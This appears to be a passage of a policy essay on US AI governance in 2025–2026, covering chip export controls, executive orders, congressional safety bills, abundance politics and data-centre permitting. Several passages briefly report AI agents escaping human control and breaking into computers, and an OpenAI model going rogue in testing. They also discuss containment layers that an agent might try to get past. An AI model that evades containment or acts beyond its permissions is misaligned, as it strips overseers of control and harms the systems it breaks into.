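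Both sides of the argument over export controls have cited DeepSeek as evidence. Critics could point out that a Chinese company had nearly caught up despite the controls. But DeepSeek had trained its model on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed to fall just within the 2022 limits and that Washington did not ban until 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the chip bans worried him more than money did. Loose controls did not stop a very good team, but it is still unknown how far that team would have got under tight ones.

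In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for that market, but it reversed the decision in July. In a letter to the commerce secretary, security experts and officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep" (Phenomenal World, 2025). In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the much faster H200.

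AI Futures' *Early US policy priorities for AGI* lists rival strategies that include restricting chip sales to China and lifting the restrictions to keep China dependent on American chips. The argument for selling is serious, because Washington could later threaten to cut off the supply. But China could train powerful models on the chips in the meantime, and it has every reason to build up its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia sells there. If AGI is only a few years away, the case for selling is weaker, because China could use the chips at once and the threat might come too late.

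Controls also need enforcement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that at hearings in early December 2026, members of Congress from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it.

The US and China had meanwhile agreed in September to hold regular discussions on AI and to have a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had also agreed to keep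 humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

These talks have not produced a limit that either country could verify. The incident channel may still be useful, because each country has its own reasons to want a quick explanation if an AI agent from the other breaks into its computers. The channel also requires much less trust than the international inspectorate that Klein doubted anyone could enforce.

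### Voluntary rules under Trump

Trump issued his own order on advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It tells the National Security Agency to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Its tests also cover much less than those in Biden's memorandum, since a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

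The law firm McDermott's briefing *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* calls the order a "notable evolution" in the administration's position. The change seems to have gone further in practice than on paper. Hashim wrote in December that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. Outsiders can't easily check this because the rules are private. Officials met the largest AI companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller companies were unhappy with the secrecy.

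At the end of September, executives including Musk, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on four layers of safety controls. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding". That same week, Gates attacked self-regulation on Klein's show.

Trump then announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He had already told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials responsible for consumer protection, defence research and federal hiring. This is closer to the concentration of expertise that Klein wanted in 2023 than anything Biden set up, although it is a committee of busy officials rather than a staff of 300 experts. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes Trump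 as saying that its job is to ensure that "America continues to lead the World" and to protect Americans' interests. Those aims will conflict whenever a safety test delays an important model. The task force has given companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and its treatment of any company that misses the date will show whether compliance is still voluntary.

### Robinson's comparison with nuclear power

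Robinson wanted government to regulate advanced AI as it does nuclear power and aviation, and to give safety far more weight than speed, according to Talking Points Memo's account of his interview with Klein. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the reasoning in Robinson's resignation essay in *The Atlantic*. Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that this method stops being acceptable when an error could be catastrophic. His example was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

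A nuclear plant has several layers of protection so that one mistake does not cause a disaster. It has a backup in case the main cooling pump fails, and generators in case the power goes out. An AI company could similarly cut its test computers off from the internet, have a separate team check them before each test, and give a third team the means to shut the test down. Robinson thought the companies did not know how to work this way, but that people in other industries did and could teach them.

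The comparison is more useful for running a company than for judging a model. Engineers can calculate what a reactor will do when a pump fails, but nobody can do that for a large AI model. Backup systems also work best when their failures are unrelated, as when a broken pump has no effect on the generator. An AI agent that is determined to finish a task may try to get past each barrier in turn. This is a reason to use more layers of protection than a power plant has, and to rely on them less.

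OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. That week it had also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that failed its safety tests. A company can therefore hold a product back without a regulator, but OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and another company might have launched the model.

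### The bills in Congress

Klein predicted in 2023 that Congress would act only after something had gone wrong, probably something banal. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped human control and broke into computers, which was stranger than he had expected. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause cited these incidents in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits, and wanted states to keep the right to set stricter rules. In December 2025, Trump had signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Lathrop GPM, *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI*).

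By 4 December there were three serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
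| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government staff inside the companies | Government safety standards, checked before a company uses a model even internally |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strongest bill and the only one with a Republican backer. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, much as Klein had proposed. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee the work, which would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. That conflicts with the argument for racing China, because automated research could turn a lead of months into a lasting one.

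Anthropic had been circulating a weaker draft of its own. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. This makes Klein's doubts in 2024 about what the companies would do once enough money was at stake look reasonable, although Anthropic's chief executive was also calling for a slowdown.

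The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost as soon as it passed, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, four months after the end of the period in which Klein had told listeners to expect AGI.

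## What does AI mean for abundance politics, and where do liberals disagree?

AI could speed up the inventing that Klein and Thompson call for in *Abundance*, but people still have to test each new drug and approve each new power line. Klein expects testing and approval to hold back the benefits unless government improves how they are done. Other liberals doubt that the benefits will be so large, or that the public will get much of them. In late 2026 the disagreement reached Congress, in a fight over whether a law to speed up building would mainly help data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models.

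### The argument of *Abundance*

Klein and Thompson published their book in March 2025, two weeks after the Buchanan episode. They complain that when something is too expensive, their fellow liberals tend to help people pay for it without asking whether there is enough of it. A city that gives renters money while blocking new flats will mostly raise its rents.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), which the economist Tyler Cowen recorded three days after the Buchanan episode, Klein illustrated the problem with a public toilet in San Francisco. The city had planned to spend $1.7 million on it, even though the park already had a water connection. No voter wanted it to cost that much, but agencies, comment periods and purchasing rules had piled up over the years, and nobody had the power or patience to say no. Klein calls this drift, and he thinks it is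 easier to fix than obstruction that people want, such as residents fighting affordable housing on their own block.

He doesn't want building to replace the welfare state. He supports child tax credits and basic health cover for everyone. His model is Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's programme for developing Covid vaccines. Officials looked for obstacles as small as the supply of vials, and the government then gave the vaccine away, so the programme dealt with both supply and cost.

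*Abundance* opens with a picture of life in 2050, in which AI has shortened the working week without cutting anybody's pay. The public shares the profits because AI companies drew on the knowledge of all humanity. The picture leaves open how a country would get there.

### Drug trials and government jobs

Cowen asked Klein what the federal government should do to prepare for AGI, and suggested laying people off as an early step. Klein wanted to decide first what the AI was for. He gave the example of drug development, where he expected AI tools to design molecules much more likely to work in the human body within five to ten years. Many of those tools would be narrow ones like AlphaFold, so this part of his argument doesn't depend on AGI.

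Somebody would still have to test the molecules. Trials need rats, monkeys and human volunteers, and all are hard to get. Scientists working on a vaccine against every coronavirus had told Klein that they spent much of their time looking for monkeys. Testing is therefore a bottleneck that limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become.

Suppose a country's chemists propose 100 drug candidates a year, but it can test only 20. One in ten tested drugs works, so the country gets two new medicines a year. AI then raises the number of candidates to 1,000. The country can still test only 20, so it gains only by choosing better ones. If AI chooses well enough that one in five works, the country gets four medicines a year, twice as many from ten times as many candidates. If it also doubled its testing to 40 drugs a year, it would get eight.

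Klein concluded that AI might at first require more staff in some agencies, because it would produce more of something than the next step could handle. He expected the same in energy, where better materials for solar panels would make it more important to issue permits quickly. Cowen agreed about the bottlenecks but wanted to staff them by moving people from elsewhere. He noted that Midjourney, an image-generation company, had only eight people when it was most inventive. He could imagine USAID, the foreign aid agency, giving away more money with 350 employees and AGI.

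Klein could imagine supporting that too, although a person would still have to put the vaccines into people's arms. He also thought Cowen's example depended little on AGI, because an agency that knew what it wanted and was willing to upset its own bureaucracy could make most of the same changes now. He agreed that the civil service rules made hiring and firing far too difficult. But he objected to firing people before the technology to replace them was working, as he thought Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was doing. He knew of people at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau who recovered money for scam victims, and AI was about to make scams easier.

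The evidence since then favours Klein on the timing. In autumn 2026 Epoch AI still had to correct the best models' work on every office task it gave them. But Cowen had a point about politics, because governments find it hard to cut jobs even when the replacement works. Klein had just faulted Buchanan for having so few plans for AGI. He offered Cowen a good method for finding the next bottleneck and one worked-out case, but that also falls short of a plan.

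### Who gets the money?

Altman had proposed an answer in 2021, in "Moore's Law for Everything", the essay behind his appearance on Klein's show. He expected AI to do more of the work, shifting income from workers to the owners of companies and land, so he proposed taxing both. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. A national fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. Altman estimated that each would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade.

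Paying people partly in shares would give them a direct stake in the growth that was taking their jobs. But Klein and Thompson's criticism of subsidies applies here. If every adult has another $13,500 and the city still blocks new flats, landlords will collect much of the money in higher rents, although the land tax would take some of it back. Congress would also have to pass the tax before the companies became powerful enough to block it.

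By the time Klein interviewed Clark in February 2026, AI agents were doing office work. Klein asked how policy could respond if agents displaced workers, according to the episode description. Entry-level jobs are a particular worry because companies give beginners small, well-defined tasks, which agents do best. Amodei, Clark's co-founder, had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

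Clark had explained his reasoning in another interview with Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025). He expected an era of "manager nerds", people who direct fleets of AI agents, and noted that start-ups with coding agents already needed fewer employees. Cowen observed that these management jobs are hard. They are especially hard for a 22-year-old, who would need a manager's judgement from the start but would have fewer simple tasks to learn it from.

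Clark thought the American economy would be growing by 3–5% a year in a decade's time. That is above the recent average, which Cowen put at 2.2%, but far below the forecasts of 20% or 30% that Cowen often heard. Clark's reasons for caution resemble Klein's bottlenecks. The fast-growing part of the economy would start small, healthcare would adopt AI slowly, and AI developers kept running into trouble in the physical world. He had just read about robot hands that succeeded 60% of the time, which he considered too unreliable for a robot in his home. He admitted, though, that he had underestimated AI many times before. At 3% growth an economy doubles in about 23 years, compared with about 32 years at 2.2%. Faster growth would leave more to share, but it would come too late for a worker who lost a job to an AI agent in 2027.

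He saw a high chance that a political movement would try to freeze jobs "in bureaucratic amber" by giving many occupations the legal protection that lawyers and doctors already have. Cowen made a good case for letting it succeed. He argued that voters accept free trade more readily when a welfare state protects them, and that they might similarly accept AI if their jobs were protected. Clark doubted that legislators could pick the jobs that gave people meaning. Abundance politics gives another reason for doubt, because allowing only licensed people to do a task deliberately creates a bottleneck. Klein had complained to Cowen that health reformers talk about insurance but seldom about training more doctors.

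Clark preferred to start with better information. Anthropic had begun publishing data on how people use Claude at work, and he wanted governments to collect such data from every AI company and tie it to policy. Cowen doubted that information changes much, since people know about global warming and mostly keep eating meat. Clark answered that measuring carbon dioxide had helped direct a lot of money toward addressing climate change. With the data, Congress would at least know which workers needed help, but that help would still need funding.

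In The Ringer's *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It’s Building It Anyway* (2026), Thompson, Klein's co-author, pressed Clark on why private companies should build AI for profit when Anthropic had compared it to nuclear weapons, which private companies may not build. Clark compared AI to a factory that makes cars, scooters and nuclear weapons at once, and called for a much larger public conversation about how to govern it. His comparison explains why one rule won't cover every use of AI, but not why private companies should own the technology while that conversation goes on.

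Klein asked Cowen what the government wanted AI to do, and the country still has no public agenda that answers that question. Prizes for solving chosen scientific problems, which Klein had suggested in 2023, would be one way to set one. Meanwhile, customers were setting a private agenda through their spending, and Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion between December 2025 and March 2026.

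### Prepare, regulate, distrust or resist

Liberals who want to prepare for AGI now, as Klein and Robinson do, don't have to be certain that it is coming. Their best argument is that preparing too early does little harm compared with preparing too late.

Narayanan's view that AI is a normal technology supports a different approach, in which existing regulators oversee AI where people use it. Bank regulators would supervise lending models, and the Food and Drug Administration would supervise medical ones. These agencies already have legal powers and know what harm looks like in their own fields, and they can act before anyone settles when AGI will arrive. But an AI company can use a powerful model internally for months before any bank or hospital buys it, and none of these agencies would supervise that use.

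A more hostile group thinks the talk of AGI is part of the problem. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna present Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast against AI hype. The notes for its episode *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) accuse leading Democrats of drawing closer to the industry and to "'AI safety' grifters". Marx (2026) makes a related argument in *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI*, a podcast episode with the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, that politicians who believe AI is all-powerful will turn to the companies for protection and pass the rules the companies suggest. That leaves less room for dealing with the harm generative AI is already doing.

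They are right that warnings about a product can also advertise it. But a company's financial interest is a reason to check its claims, and doesn't show that they are false. Present and future harms have also become harder to separate. When AI agents broke into computers in the summer of 2026, both people who feared rogue AI and people who cared only about existing damage had reason to worry.

Josh Marshall shared the doubts Robinson had when he joined OpenAI. Marshall wanted a narrator he could trust, someone who had seen the work from inside but did not come from Silicon Valley or what he calls the "REL world", the circle he associates with warnings of existential risk. Robinson nearly fit that description. He was not a programmer or data scientist, and he had links to Washington and its think tanks. His job had been to explain OpenAI's models to outsiders, so he depended on engineers for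 much of what he knew.

Marshall wrote in Talking Points Memo that Robinson's case for nuclear-style regulation was "eminently reasonable". He thought much the same policy was needed whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or the companies are merely reckless. He was much less persuaded by "alignment", the aim of making AI behave as people intend and in line with human values. He suspected that nobody had worked out what it meant, or that it was impossible, because intelligence and human values are more complicated than people discussing alignment acknowledge.

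This partial agreement could be useful in Congress, since people who disagree about AGI could still vote for compulsory testing and accident reports. But it would not extend to a limit on how fast models may improve, which makes sense only to someone who thinks rapid improvement is dangerous in itself. It also doesn't resolve disputes over data centres, which many people oppose for reasons unconnected with how intelligent AI might become.

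### The permitting law

On 3 December 2026 Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which did much of what abundance politics recommends. It applies to transmission lines, pipelines, public transport and many other projects. Geman (2026) reports in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* that the law limits lawsuits over permits and the length of environmental reviews. It gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines. It also protects permits that agencies have already issued, which renewable energy companies wanted because the Trump administration had been obstructing their projects.

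Unions and clean energy companies supported the law, while environmental and tribal groups opposed it, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). Far more Democrats voted against it than for it in both the House and the Senate.

Opponents of the bill focused on data centres. *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026), a letter to Congress from 185 organizations, argued that the bill would bring a rush of gas-powered data centres. Gas power planned specifically for data centres had already grown from about 4 gigawatts in early 2024 to more than 189. The groups expected faster pipeline permits to add to this, and they expected states, tribes and local people to lose ways to object. More than 120 legal scholars also asked House leaders to amend the bill heavily or reject it, according to *From Data Centers to Silencing Community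 Voices* (Gumm, 2026).

Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator and one of the bipartisan permitting bill's four sponsors, called the bill a "whack against an industry run amok". He was referring to its requirement that data centres pay for their own grid connections. ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) contrasts this requirement with passing the cost on to households. Some supporters went further and claimed that the bill would not help data centres at all.

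Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) rejects both that claim and the opposite one, that the bill was an unqualified gift to the industry. The article cites a leaked transcript in which opponents planned, within hours of the bill's release, to link it to data centres. The strategy was shrewd because 71% of Americans in Heatmap's polling would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

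The two sides mostly agreed on how the law would work. If permits limit the power supply, loosening them helps whoever needs the most power, which in 2026 was often an AI company. They disagreed about whether the country should want that result. Abundance politics has no ready answer, because it calls for building what people need, and a large majority did not want AI data centers built near them.

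When Cowen asked Klein which argument against abundance troubled him most, Klein chose voice, meaning citizens' power to object. China built 23,000 miles of high-speed railway while California failed to build 500, but China did so by overriding people. Klein wanted a balance between building and voice but admitted he did not know where it should be. He thought public hearings were a poor guide to what the public wants, since the people who turn up to block affordable housing already live nearby, and the families who would move in are absent.

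That argument is weaker for a data centre. The people missing from the hearing are AI users and shareholders across the country, who lose little if the company has to build somewhere else. The neighbours live with the noise, the demand for water and perhaps higher electricity bills. A poll also reaches people who never attend hearings, so Heatmap's 71% is harder to dismiss than a crowded town meeting. Making data centres pay for the grid addresses the complaint about bills but not the ones about noise and water.

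The argument continued after Congress voted. In the left-wing magazine *The New Republic*, Regunberg (2026), in *The Abundance Movement Shows Its True Colors*, treated the law as proof that abundance was a right-wing project, and pointed to the delight of Stephen Miller, the White House chief of staff. Lowman (2026), in *The Left is Misrepresenting the Permitting Reform Bill*, defended it in the *Washington Monthly* as a major advance on affordability and climate. Miller's approval shows little by itself, since Whitehouse and the clean energy industry approved too. The better reason for liberals to worry is that Trump's officials will apply the law, and its protection for existing permits does not help a wind farm that never gets one.

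### The midterms and 2028

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and many of the winners had promised to protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the party's strategists read the result. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, told a conference in Denver that they were "watching the birth of a new political issue" and that voters in both parties favoured regulation. Rob Flaherty, who co-founded the campaign group Tomorrow Together, thought voters had not known which party to trust on AI at the start of the campaign and now leaned towards the Democrats because of Trump.

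Flaherty's group had spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more regulation, so he had reason to think the issue mattered. A party that wins so widely usually wins for many reasons, and this evidence is not enough to credit the result to AI. The anger about data centres was real, but it is not the same as support for AI safety laws. A voter who stops a data centre from opening nearby may be content even if the company builds it in another state and trains the same model there.

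Democrats may not keep their advantage. Symons (2026), who opposes the permitting bill, warned them in *The BAAJA Data Center Trap* that Republicans meant to turn anger over data centres against them in 2028. He quotes Kevin Roberts, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, as telling a meeting after the election that his side had made an "underappreciated mistake" on data centres. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida and a likely presidential candidate, had already distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry.

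Before the election, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that Democrats were turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry for the presidential race. Democrats have not yet agreed on what they would do in office. Testing models before release, protecting jobs, sharing the profits and blocking data centres would all count as tough on AI, but a president who wanted cheap energy and new medicines might want to build some of those data centres. Tomorrow Together is putting an initial $1.1 million into research on how to talk to voters about AI. Maddie Kriger, its chief program officer, thinks there could be worse AI incidents within a year and wants the group to be ready to act if they happen.
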